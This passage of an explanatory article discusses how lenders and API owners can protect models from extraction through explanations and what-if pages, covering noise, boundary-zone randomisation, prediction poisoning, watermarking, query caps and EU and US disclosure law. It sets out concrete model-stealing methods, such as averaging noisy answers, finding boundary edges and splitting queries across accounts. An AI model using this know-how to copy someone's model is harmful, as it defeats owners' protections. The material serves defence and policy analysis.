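Suppose 60 of the 200 past applicants have debts above $35,000 and 90 rent their homes. The debt condition excludes more people, so the method adds it first. If only 15 of the remaining 60 have been in their jobs for less than three years, it might add that next. The applicant then reads that the lender refused her because her income is below $30,000, her debt is above $35,000 and she has been in her job for less than three years. The lender does refuse everyone who fits this description, but the explanation now covers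 15 past applicants instead of 200.

Finding the best set of conditions is NP-hard. Adding the best single condition at each step is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many people as the best possible set would, and usually takes less than 0.1 seconds. An optimization program can find the best set, but it is slower.

Zhong and colleagues tested FaithfulDefense on three credit datasets, covering 10,459, 1,000 and 480 people. The attacker knew how common each feature's values were and could make 2,000 queries. FaithfulDefense's explanations covered fewer refused people than explanations that quoted the rule itself or added random conditions. On the two larger datasets, FaithfulDefense also usually led to more errors in the attacker's copies, sometimes about as many as when the service gave no explanations. The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset.

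The comparison with LIME was closer. When the attacker chose new queries by changing the features in earlier explanations, FaithfulDefense sometimes protected the model at least as well as LIME for the first 1,000 queries, then slightly worse. An attacker can add truthful explanations to her copy of the model as rules, since anyone who fits one is certain to be refused. LIME's explanations are less useful for this because, when used as rules, they wrongly refused between 3% and 20% of the people the model approved.

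FaithfulDefense also works for decision trees and other models that a lender can convert into rules. These include generalized additive models with few steps in their curves. The lender's linear formula can be converted only if the lender first sorts income and debt into bins. A lender with a more complex model would have to replace it, but might not lose much accuracy. On the largest dataset, the rule-based model was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the best complex model.

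The main objection is that these explanations can mislead the people who receive them. The applicant might pay off her debt because the explanation mentions it, and the lender would refuse her again because her income is still below $30,000. Zhong and her co-authors reply that the lender could have split its rule into two narrower rules that lead to the same decisions and quoted one of them. That makes the explanation true but not useful as advice. They say explicitly that the method isn't meant to provide recourse, partly because recourse reveals which features the model uses.

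An interactive page would also undo much of the protection. The applicant could lower the debt on the form, add a few years to her time in the job, and see that the lender still refuses her. She would learn from that single query that neither condition was needed for the refusal, and with eleven more she could find the $30,000 limit. An attacker could do the same, but an honest applicant would have even more reason to, because she would learn that paying off her debt won't get her the loan.

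## Adding noise to answers and explanations

A service can also add random noise to its answers so that no single answer shows exactly where the boundary lies. Unlike rounding, noise can change the answer when someone repeats a question. The lender could add noise to its scores, to decisions near the boundary, to feature attributions, or to the search that finds a counterfactual.

Take an applicant with an income of $48,000 and a debt of $40,000, whom the lender narrowly refuses:

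| Where the lender adds noise | Exact answer | Possible noisy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 40% | 46% |
| Label near the boundary | "Refused" | "Approved" |
| Feature attribution | Income +9.6, debt −4 | Income +8.9, debt −4.6 |
| Counterfactual | "Earn $50,000" | "Earn $49,000" |

Noise makes the score and attribution inexact, but it makes the label and counterfactual false. If the applicant follows the noisy counterfactual by raising her income to $49,000 and applies again, the lender will refuse her again.

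### How averaging removes noise

Suppose the lender adds fresh noise to every score, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An attacker can reduce the noise by requesting the same applicant's score many times and averaging the results, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The average of n scores has a standard deviation of 5/√n points, which is 0.5 points for 100 scores. For an applicant near the boundary, an error of 5 points corresponds to about $1,000 of income, and an error of 0.5 points to about $100. At 100 requests per score, an attack that needed three exact scores now needs 300 noisy ones.

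Repeating also works against noisy labels. Suppose the lender reverses each decision with probability 0.2, independently every time. If the attacker asks 11 times and goes with the majority, she is wrong only when at least six of the answers are wrong:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.012, for k from 6 to 11.

The attacker's majority answer to each question is therefore wrong about 1.2% of the time, and finding the lender's line takes her 242 labels instead of 22. There is still a 23% chance that at least one of the 22 majorities is wrong and sends a search the wrong way. Repeating each question 21 times instead of 11 lowers that chance to 2% and raises the total to 462 labels.

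*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who works out as she goes how many times to repeat each query. For a linear model with n features, she picks n + 1 independent inputs, submits each one twice, and calculates how uncertain the average scores are. She doubles the number of repeats until the uncertainty is small enough, then solves the equations as if the scores were exact. If the noise were 5 points and she wanted each average to be within 1 point with 95% confidence, she would stop at 128 repeats. A lifetime cap of 100 queries would stop her before that, unless she had more accounts.

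The lender could store its first answer to each question and return it whenever someone repeats the question. The attacker then can't correct a wrong answer by asking again, but she can ask about nearby inputs. Suppose she tries all 101 slider positions from $45,000 to $55,000, once each, and the lender has reversed about 20 of the labels. She picks the cut-off that disagrees with the fewest labels, which will usually be within $500 of the true one. In a form with 20 features, she could also change one that hardly affects the decision and get a new answer to almost the same question.

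With noisy scores, she doesn't need to plan any of this, because fitting one model to the answers from many different applications averages out the noise.

### Noise only near the boundary

Reversing one decision in five would mislead every kind of applicant, including those the lender would clearly approve. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, propose reversing decisions only near the boundary, where they reveal the most. Their boundary differentially private layer sits between the model and the user. It borrows from differential privacy, a method of adding noise so that an output reveals little about any single hidden fact. The owner chooses the width of a zone on either side of the boundary, and the layer handles each question as follows:

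1. If someone has already submitted exactly this input and received a noisy answer, return the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, run the model to get the true decision.
3. Raise and lower each feature in turn by the width of the zone, and run the model on each altered input.
4. If none of these changes the decision, treat the input as outside the zone and return the true decision.
5. If any of them changes the decision, return the true decision with probability p and the opposite one otherwise. Store the answer.

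Suppose the lender sets the width at $5,000. The applicant with an income of $48,000 is inside the zone, because the lender would approve her at $53,000. The applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $40,000 is outside it, because the lender would still refuse her if either figure changed by $5,000. The check takes up to two extra runs of the model per feature, which is up to four runs for two features and up to 40 for 20.

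The probability of a true answer is

p = 1/2 + √(e²ᵋ − 1) / (2 + 2eᵋ),

where a smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 1, the layer reverses 16% of the decisions in the zone. At ε = 0.01, the setting in most of the experiments, it reverses 46.5% and its answers are close to coin tosses. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives 48% for the same setting, which doesn't match the formula.

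The formula for p comes from a guarantee about pairs of answers. For someone who sees noisy answers to two questions in the zone, the probability that the true decisions agree, divided by the probability that they differ, always lies between e⁻ᵋ and eᵋ. At ε = 0.01, seeing "approved" twice raises the chance that the true decisions agree from 50% to only 50.25%.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on logistic regressions and small neural networks, trained on the Adult data and on a dataset of poisonous and edible mushrooms. The attacker sent up to 20,000 label queries, many of them close to the boundary, and trained a copy on the answers. The layer made little difference over the first 5,000 queries, but after that it lowered the copies' fidelity inside the zone by up to 12%. In most cases fidelity stopped rising before 5,000 queries, and in the slowest cases it levelled off at 15,000 to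 20,000. More than 80% of all answers were still true, except with the logistic regression trained on Adult.

The width of the zone affected fidelity more than the amount of noise did. Making the zone eight times as wide lowered fidelity by up to 12%, while reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4%. Reducing ε this much raises the share of reversed decisions from 22% to 46%, according to the formula. An owner who keeps ε at 0.64 could therefore give far fewer false answers, although copies of the model would be slightly more faithful.

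### What the boundary layer leaves exposed

The guarantee covers only two answers at a time, so it doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't find the boundary inside the zone, however many queries she makes. At ε = 0.01, a true answer is still more likely than a false one, and she can combine many answers. If she asks about 1,000 different applications on the refused side of the zone, the layer will refuse about 535 of them, and the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. Storing the answers doesn't prevent this, because she never repeats a question.

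With a simple model, she can find the boundary with fewer labels by looking for the edges of the noisy zone. Suppose she keeps the debt at $40,000 and moves the income slider. The page shows only refusals below $45,000, only approvals from $55,000 upwards, and a mix in between. The zone extends equally far on both sides of the boundary, so the boundary must be near the middle, at $50,000. Trying every $100 step from $40,000 to $60,000 takes 201 labels, which she can collect in one drag if the slider updates live. The attacker in the experiments trained her copy on the noisy answers as if they were true, so the levelling-off shows only the limits of that attack.

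*Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (2022), by the same researchers, replaces the zone with noise that fades as an input gets further from the boundary. This removes the zone's edges and lowered fidelity further in their tests, but it also gives false answers to people far from the boundary. At the paper's main setting, the formula implies that a person whose distance from the boundary is half of a feature's whole range would still get a false decision 12% of the time.

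They also tested the original version on image classifiers, against attackers who used unrelated photographs. Fidelity fell by 1.5% when the attacker chose photographs at random. When she looked for images near the boundary, it fell by 4% for handwritten digits and 2.7% for CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues suspect that changing one feature at a time is an unreliable way to find the boundary when the input has thousands of pixels. They also say the layer can't stop attacks that use probabilities, so it wouldn't protect a page that shows exact scores beside noisy decisions.

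Yan and colleagues claim that the layer can't withstand their averaging attack. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) adds the condition that the layer doesn't store its answers. The original layer does store them, so repeating the same question fails against it. Yan and colleagues' experiments also used a default of ε = 1, at which a few repeats are enough to outvote the false answers. An owner who leaves out the storage to save memory would be fully exposed to the attack.

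Another criticism doesn't depend on storage. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) points out that an attacker who makes many queries can still build a copy with nearly 90% fidelity despite the layer.

As a remedy, Yan and colleagues propose increasing the noise as a user learns more about the model. Their monitor compares each question and answer with the model's training data to estimate how much of the model the user has obtained, and lowers ε as that estimate rises. When the estimate reaches the owner's limit, ε reaches zero, and every answer that the boundary layer randomizes is equally likely to be either label.

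In a test on a spam filter with 46 features and a limit of 60%, the monitor alone raised the alarm after 17 repeats of 47 queries (799 in all), when the copy already agreed with the filter on 70% of test emails. An older monitor needed 36 repeats, by which time agreement had reached 90%. However, an applicant who explores her options for a long time would also get less and less reliable answers, and an attacker could start again with a new account.

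### Misleading the attacker's training

Some defenses choose false answers deliberately instead of at random. Prediction poisoning alters the reported probabilities to push the attacker's copy in the wrong direction as it trains. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 60% probability of approval, and the copy gives her 55%. Reporting 60% would move the copy's estimate up. If the lender reports 51% instead, the estimate moves down, although both models still approve her. The lender can't see the copy, so it has to guess what the copy would predict.

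With adaptive misinformation, the service estimates how far an input differs from the model's normal data. For the most unusual inputs, it relies on a second model trained to give wrong answers.

*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports how both defenses affected the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 91.56% without them. Adaptive misinformation reduced accuracy to 91.23%, 89.10% or 85.14%, depending on how aggressive the setting was. Prediction poisoning left accuracy unchanged at its weaker setting and reduced it to 89.45% at its stronger one.

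The paper also presents a label-only attack, which it reports can evade both defenses. The weaker form of prediction poisoning changes the probabilities but leaves the most likely answer alone, so an attacker who ignores the probabilities avoids it completely. Adaptive misinformation is harder to avoid that way because it changes the labels too, but it depends on the attacker's inputs looking unusual. Someone with realistic data would receive mostly true answers, as the attacker with similar images did when Dziedzic and colleagues tried to slow her down with puzzles.

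Adaptive misinformation would also lead a lender to give false answers to some genuine applicants. An applicant with a high income, a large debt and a very short work history may be genuine, but the lender would be more likely to give her a false answer because she is unusual. Oliynyk and colleagues observe more generally that attackers can fool many defenses against model stealing, and that others work only under specific conditions.

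### Noise on attributions and counterfactuals

Adding noise to feature attributions hides a model's weights only until an attacker has collected enough attributions. Without noise, the applicant who earned $30,000 and owed $40,000 found the exact weights by dividing the two attributions by 3 and 4, her income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars. If the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each attribution, her estimates of the weights will typically be off by 0.33 and 0.25. Combining 100 answers about similar but different applicants reduces the typical errors to about 0.03.

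Oksuz and colleagues describe a test of altered explanations against DMEAE, an attack that copies image classifiers with the help of LIME or image-based explanations. The defender made small calculated changes to the explanations, which changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on photographed house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that even a visible change may leave enough of the explanation's structure for the attacker to use. The explanations may also have added little to begin with, since the attacker trained on the predictions as well.

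Ezzeddine and colleagues used differential privacy to add noise to the program that generates counterfactuals. According to Oksuz and co-authors, exact counterfactuals helped an attacker copy neural networks trained on tabular data, while the private ones lowered the copies' agreement with the target towards the level reached without counterfactuals. The private counterfactuals were still somewhat useful as recourse.

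This is a much better result than the one for altered attributions, but the two experiments used different attacks, data and amounts of noise, so they don't prove that counterfactuals are easier to protect. The attacker also still received the model's predictions, so noisy counterfactuals are at best as safe as no counterfactuals. Since the lender could get that protection by removing the advice, adding noise is worthwhile only if people can still rely on the noisy advice.

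Adding noise to one of a model's outputs doesn't protect the others. MemGuard, a defense that alters scores to hide whose records were in the training data, left the explanations unchanged. Attackers who used the explanations still scored between 0.872 and 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DeepLeak, a different study, added noise and made other changes to the explanations themselves, which reduced this kind of leakage by 46.5% to 95% with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. These results are encouraging for the privacy of people in the training data, but they don't show that the same noise prevents anyone from copying the model.

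### Private training protects records, not the model

A model trained with differential privacy isn't necessarily hard to copy, though owners may assume it is. The usual method limits how much each training record can change the model and adds noise at every training step. The finished model would then be nearly the same whether or not any particular person's record was in the data, so it reveals little about that person.

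But the noise enters during training, and the finished model gives consistent answers. If private training shifts the lender's rule to 2.1 × income − debt = 6.2, the applicant with the slider can find the new line with 22 labels, just as she found the old one. Yan and colleagues make the same point about a defense that adds noise while a regression model is training. The trained model is still linear, so an attacker can solve equations for its weights.

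Private training does limit one harm from copying, because a thief who examines her copy to find out whose records the lender used will learn little. The privacy guarantee for the training records also covers anything calculated from the private model alone, including explanations and stolen copies. It doesn't automatically cover other data that an explanation method uses, such as the background records for LIME or the details a new applicant enters.

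Private training can also make advice worse. According to one study cited by Oksuz and colleagues, it may move the boundary and make recourse harder to act on. In another study they cite, private training at practical settings substantially damaged both predictions and explanations. A lender might accept those drawbacks to protect its past customers, but it would still need a separate defense against copying.

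### What false advice costs an applicant

Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of $5,000 to the income it recommends. The applicant who earns $30,000 needs $50,000 to be approved, but half the time the recommendation will be lower than that. If the page shows $46,000, she might spend a year reaching it and then be refused again. No published study appears to have measured how often noisy advice leads to a second refusal.

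The lender could add a safety margin of $10,000, so that only about 2% of the answers are too low. The average answer would then be $60,000, $10,000 more than she needs. The lender could instead check every answer against the model and draw new noise if the answer is too low. All the advice would then work, and on average it would be only $4,000 too high. But an attacker who knows that every answer is high enough can take the lowest instead of averaging them, and the lowest of 20 answers with fresh noise is on average only about $300 above the true requirement.

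Noisy labels cause a harm that is harder to notice. In most of the experiments with the boundary layer, the zone extended a sixteenth of each feature's range on either side of the boundary, which is $12,500 on the lender's income slider. An applicant who earns $51,000 and owes $40,000 qualifies for the loan, but at ε = 0.01 the page would tell her 46% of the time that she doesn't. She may never apply, and the lender would then see no complaint or second refusal that could reveal the mistake.

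An applicant who knew about the noise could protect herself against it by trying many nearby incomes and going with the majority answer. Few applicants would think to do this, but an attacker would do it routinely.

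## Choosing a combination that still serves users

No single limit stops every attack, so an owner usually needs several. An owner who thinks only about attackers will keep removing detail until the page no longer helps anyone, so it makes sense to start with the users:

1. Write down what people use the page for and which answers they can't do without.
2. Find out what the law obliges the owner to tell them.
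3. Choose the least detailed answers that satisfy both.
4. Set the query cap slightly above what honest users need.
5. Close the side channels, meaning every other route to answers from the same model.
6. Repeat the test extraction with an attacker who knows all of these choices.

A refused applicant mainly needs advice that will still work once she has followed it. That can take months, and the lender may update its model in the meantime. Adding a safety margin helps advice survive updates, but *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) found that such advice pushes people towards profiles where approvals are already common. These profiles mostly reflect how the majority behaves, so underrepresented groups bear more of the burden. The paper proposes that the lender share the burden of keeping advice valid. When several new models perform equally well, the lender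 can deploy one that keeps its old advice valid. This is harder if the lender changes its model often to frustrate attackers.

To set the cap, the lender can watch honest people use a trial version. If nearly all of them stop within 25 answers, a cap of 30 will inconvenience few of them.

Side channels are easy to miss because different teams often run them. The page may hide the score while the refusal email includes it, or a portal for loan brokers may return exact probabilities. An attacker will use whichever channel reveals the most, so the cap has to cover the website, the app and the phone line together.

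The attacker in the final test should know the rounding step, the cap and the rule for choosing advice, because a former employee would know them and a patient outsider could work out most of them. If the defense fails against this attacker, the lender is relying on the secrecy of those details to protect the decision boundary.

### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU.

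A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data get the same value, which would have given her most of the scoring system.

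The CJEU held that the company need not disclose its full algorithm, but must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula alone isn't enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual, though the court didn't require it and treated it as one acceptable answer.

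The company also can't refuse just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authority, and more work for regulators.

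Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, it also covers decisions in which a person takes part.

The date on which this right applies is not entirely clear, but on the wording alone it has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, whose text the Council of the European Union (2026) published, moved the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* includes creditworthiness assessment among the uses with the later date. But the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and this right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

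A lender could still argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that launches a scorecard today might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 for years. A cautious lender would provide one anyway, since the GDPR already requires a similar explanation if no human takes part in the decision.

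In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, either in its notice or when the applicant asks. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2022 that a lender owes these reasons even if it uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. Regulators can withdraw guidance without changing the regulation, so a lender should check the Bureau's current position before relying on that statement.

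| Law | Which decisions | What the person must receive | Free probing | A counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Not required | Not required, but may be enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on most Annex III high-risk systems, with significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required | Not required |
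| Regulation B | US credit refusals | The specific principal reasons | Not required | Not required |

A what-if page is therefore optional, and the lender can restrict it heavily without breaking any of these rules. The lender has less freedom with the explanation itself, because deliberately false reasons would be hard to reconcile with a duty to explain what the company "actually applied".

Even FaithfulDefense looks doubtful under the GDPR, because it adds true but irrelevant facts to an applicant's explanation, and she may mistake them for reasons why the lender refused her. Zhong and her co-authors would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that wouldn't alert her to the irrelevant facts already in the explanation.

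### A credit scorecard with a public what-if page

Suppose a lender uses a linear scorecard with 20 numerical features, and its what-if page shows anyone an exact probability for any values they enter. The attacker needs 20 independent points on the boundary. The table adds one limit at a time, assuming that each binary search takes eleven decisions, as it did on the income slider.

| Limit added | What an attacker needs | Cost to honest users | What remains |
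|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 exact probabilities | None | One person can copy the scorecard in minutes |
| Decisions only, with no scores or exact advice | About 220 decisions | They can't see how close they are | One person can still do it in an afternoon |
| Lifetime cap of 30 decisions per account | 8 accounts | Small, since 30 decisions allow two full searches and eight other tries | Opening eight accounts is easy |
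| Only verified applicants, who can change 15 of the 20 features | About 10 people | Nobody can explore before applying | A broker or a paid group |
| One exact recommendation restored for each refused applicant | About 7 people | None, and applicants regain useful advice | The same, with fewer recruits |

Verification raises the number needed from eight accounts to ten people because one applicant can't finish a search that another began. Each person can complete two searches within the cap, which gives two points on the boundary. The recommendation gives each person a third point, which lowers the number needed to seven.

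Restoring the advice therefore weakens the lender's protection only slightly. The attacker needs three fewer recruits, and every refused applicant learns one change that would work. The recommendation should change only one feature, though, because a single letter giving the smallest Euclidean change across all 15 adjustable features would reveal their relative weights.

The seven recruits must also be close enough to the boundary to reach it with the changes the page allows. If only a third of willing people are that close, the attacker has to find 21. At $200 each, she would pay between $1,400 and $4,200. That price will stop a curious student but not a competitor who values the scorecard at more than a few thousand dollars.

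With this combination, the lender still sends the reasons the law requires. It could also publish a rough guide for people who haven't applied, such as the typical incomes of approved borrowers, to replace some of the information they lose because of verification. If the same page used a neural network whose boundary bends often, the last two limits would protect the model much better.

### A large image classifier behind an API

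If a company sells image recognition through an API and its model only labels products in photographs, the model makes no decisions about people, so none of the three laws requires an explanation. The company only needs to consult its customers before removing explanations.

The closest measurements come from CIFAR-10, which has small images in only ten classes, so a large commercial classifier would probably take more queries to copy. The table compares an attacker who has images like the target's with one who must generate them.

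| Limit | Attacker with similar images | Attacker who generates images | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 labels for 91.7% accuracy | 2.5 million queries for about 81% accuracy | None |
| No gradients | No change | 20 million queries for about 81% accuracy | Developers can't see which pixels mattered |
| Labels only | No change | Loses the scores she uses to estimate gradients | They can't send uncertain images to a person for checking |
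| 100,000 queries per account per month | No change | 200 accounts to make 20 million queries in a month | Large customers need separate agreements |
| Computational puzzles | 24% slower | About nine times slower | About 23% slower for an honest user |

These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show how well the limits work together. Individually, none of the limits seriously hinders the attacker with similar images. Her 8,000 queries fit within one account's monthly allowance.

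The company should probably keep returning probabilities if customers rely on them. Removing them would hurt those customers every day and wouldn't stop the more efficient attacker. Gradients are easier to give up because few customers need them routinely, and the company could offer them under contract to those who do. Oksuz and colleagues found no defense that works uniformly, so they recommend matching each defense to the asset it protects and to the way an attacker obtains the explanation.

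The remaining risk depends mostly on who can get suitable images. Anyone can collect photographs of shoes, but if the classifier detects rare faults in turbine blades, a competitor may have no images of them. In that case, the cap blocks the only practical attack.

### Access for auditors

The scorecard's limits would also obstruct people who want to check whether the lender discriminates. Suppose an auditor wants to compare approval rates for two groups, with a margin of error of five percentage points on the difference. She needs about 770 applications from each group, or 1,540 decisions. At 30 decisions per account, she would need 52 accounts, and opening that many would make her look like an attacker.

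She can't avoid the problem by auditing a copy instead of querying the real model, because Baltz and colleagues found that fairness measures vary among copies that are almost equally faithful.

Explanations can make an auditor's work much shorter. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri studied how explanations help an auditor check whether a linear classifier or decision tree is sensitive to a particular feature. They found counterfactuals extremely helpful. Anchors, which are conditions under which a decision stays the same, may not help in the worst case but do help on average.

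In a linear model, the smallest Euclidean change that flips the decision is proportional to the weights. If the tool was free to change gender but left it untouched, gender has no weight, so an auditor needs only one explanation to check this. A competitor could learn all the other weights from the same explanation, so the explanation most useful to an auditor also leaks the most.

A lender could resolve this by giving verified auditors, bound by a duty of confidentiality, a separate channel with unrestricted inputs, exact answers and a high query cap. But the lender would then choose its own critics. It could approve a friendly consultancy and reject a journalist, or threaten to withdraw access before an unwelcome report.

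That objection is strong enough that the lender shouldn't decide who qualifies. A regulator could approve auditors under published criteria and hear appeals from those it rejects. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets is a useful model, because the authority or court sees the protected information and decides what to release. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already demand any information they need from a company, and their staff have a duty of secrecy.

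Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can similarly obtain documentation through the national authorities that supervise AI systems. But journalists and campaign groups don't get this power, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several countries had yet to appoint some of these authorities. For now, an auditor outside government may depend on the lender's goodwill.

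The public page should therefore remain useful for independent checks. The lender might show approved auditors a fairer model than the one it uses, and outsiders can test for this by comparing the two models' answers. If the models disagreed on 10% of applications, 30 randomly chosen comparisons would reveal at least one disagreement 96% of the time. The concern is realistic. In the Austrian case, the score the woman received contradicted the assessment that lost her the contract. To let her check, the court's expert had proposed giving her a list of other scores produced by the same rule over a year.

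### Proving that someone copied the model

A lender that can't prevent copying might try to prove it afterwards. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, by Guo and colleagues, proposes changing each counterfactual slightly so that a statistical test can recognize models trained on them. The paper reports that the test identifies such copies accurately and that the changes needn't make the advice worse.

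In a simple version, the lender prepares two equally good recommendations for each refused applicant, sends one at random and keeps the other secret. If it later suspects a competitor of training a model on the recommendations it sent, it submits 100 of these pairs to that model and counts how often the sent version gets the higher score. A model that wasn't trained on them should score the sent version higher about half the time, and has only a 0.2% chance of doing so in 65 or more pairs. A neural network trained on the sent versions may score them higher much more often, because training raises its confidence on the examples it has seen.

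The test cannot detect copying by attackers who don't train on the recommendations. An attacker might use a recommendation only to locate the boundary, then train on points she has labelled herself, leaving out the marked examples. If she instead solves for the weights of a linear scorecard, her copy scores both versions as the original does, so it does not favour the one the lender sent. An attacker who did train on marked examples could try to weaken the mark by training further on other data, so a lender should test whether the mark survives this before relying on watermarks.

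The lender also needs access to the suspected copy. If a competitor uses the copy internally or shows only approvals and refusals, the lender has little or nothing to compare. A lender that tests 50 innocent competitors has about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should require stronger evidence when it searches widely than when it already has a suspect.

Watermarking is most useful for neural networks whose owners offer counterfactuals under terms that forbid copying. It adds almost nothing for the linear scorecard, the model that most needs another defense.

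### When to accept disclosure

If seven people can copy the scorecard, the lender should ask how much keeping it secret is worth. Much of a lender's advantage may come from its data, cost of funds and existing customers, which a competitor can't copy through a what-if page. The scorecard also fits the lender's own applicants and may work worse on another lender's.

Zhong and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that many organizations depend on keeping their models proprietary and that lenders wouldn't use a model that outsiders could easily reverse-engineer. Companies might then use complex models with unfaithful explanations instead. This concern is serious for a company that sells scores, since the model is its product, but weaker for a lender that earns its money from loans.

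A modest way for a lender to accept disclosure is to keep the exact what-if page, assume that anyone who wants the scorecard has it, and stop spending money on puzzles and detectors. The lender may still limit traffic to keep the site running.

The lender can instead publish its scorecard, so that applicants can calculate their own results without creating an account and auditors don't need permission. This is a good choice when people can improve their scores only by becoming better risks, for example by paying off debts. If they can also raise their scores through something easy that doesn't make them better risks, such as opening more credit cards, publication is a bad choice. The lender should then consider removing that feature, because applicants may discover it from their refusal letters anyway.

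A lender can publish its credit rules and still keep its fraud checks secret, because honest applicants rarely need advice on how to avoid being flagged for fraud. The credit and fraud models should run separately, so that applicants can't use a what-if page for credit decisions to learn how the fraud model works.

Before publishing, the lender has to check whether the model reveals anything about the people in its training data. A linear scorecard with 20 weights fitted to a million records is unlikely to expose much about any one of them, but a large forest could. Oksuz and colleagues point out that query controls no longer help once an owner has released a global explanation, because people can study it for as long as they like.

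Publishing the scorecard would also disqualify it from trade secret protection under the EU directive that the CJEU cites. The directive protects information only if it isn't generally known or readily accessible, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender with an unrestricted page that lets anyone calculate the weights might also struggle to meet this test, although the judgment doesn't address that situation. A lender that wants to be able to sue copiers therefore has a reason to keep caps and terms of use, even if they wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

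Even after publication, the lender would have to tell a refused applicant in plain language how it used her data, because under the CJEU's judgment, giving someone a complex formula doesn't count as an explanation.
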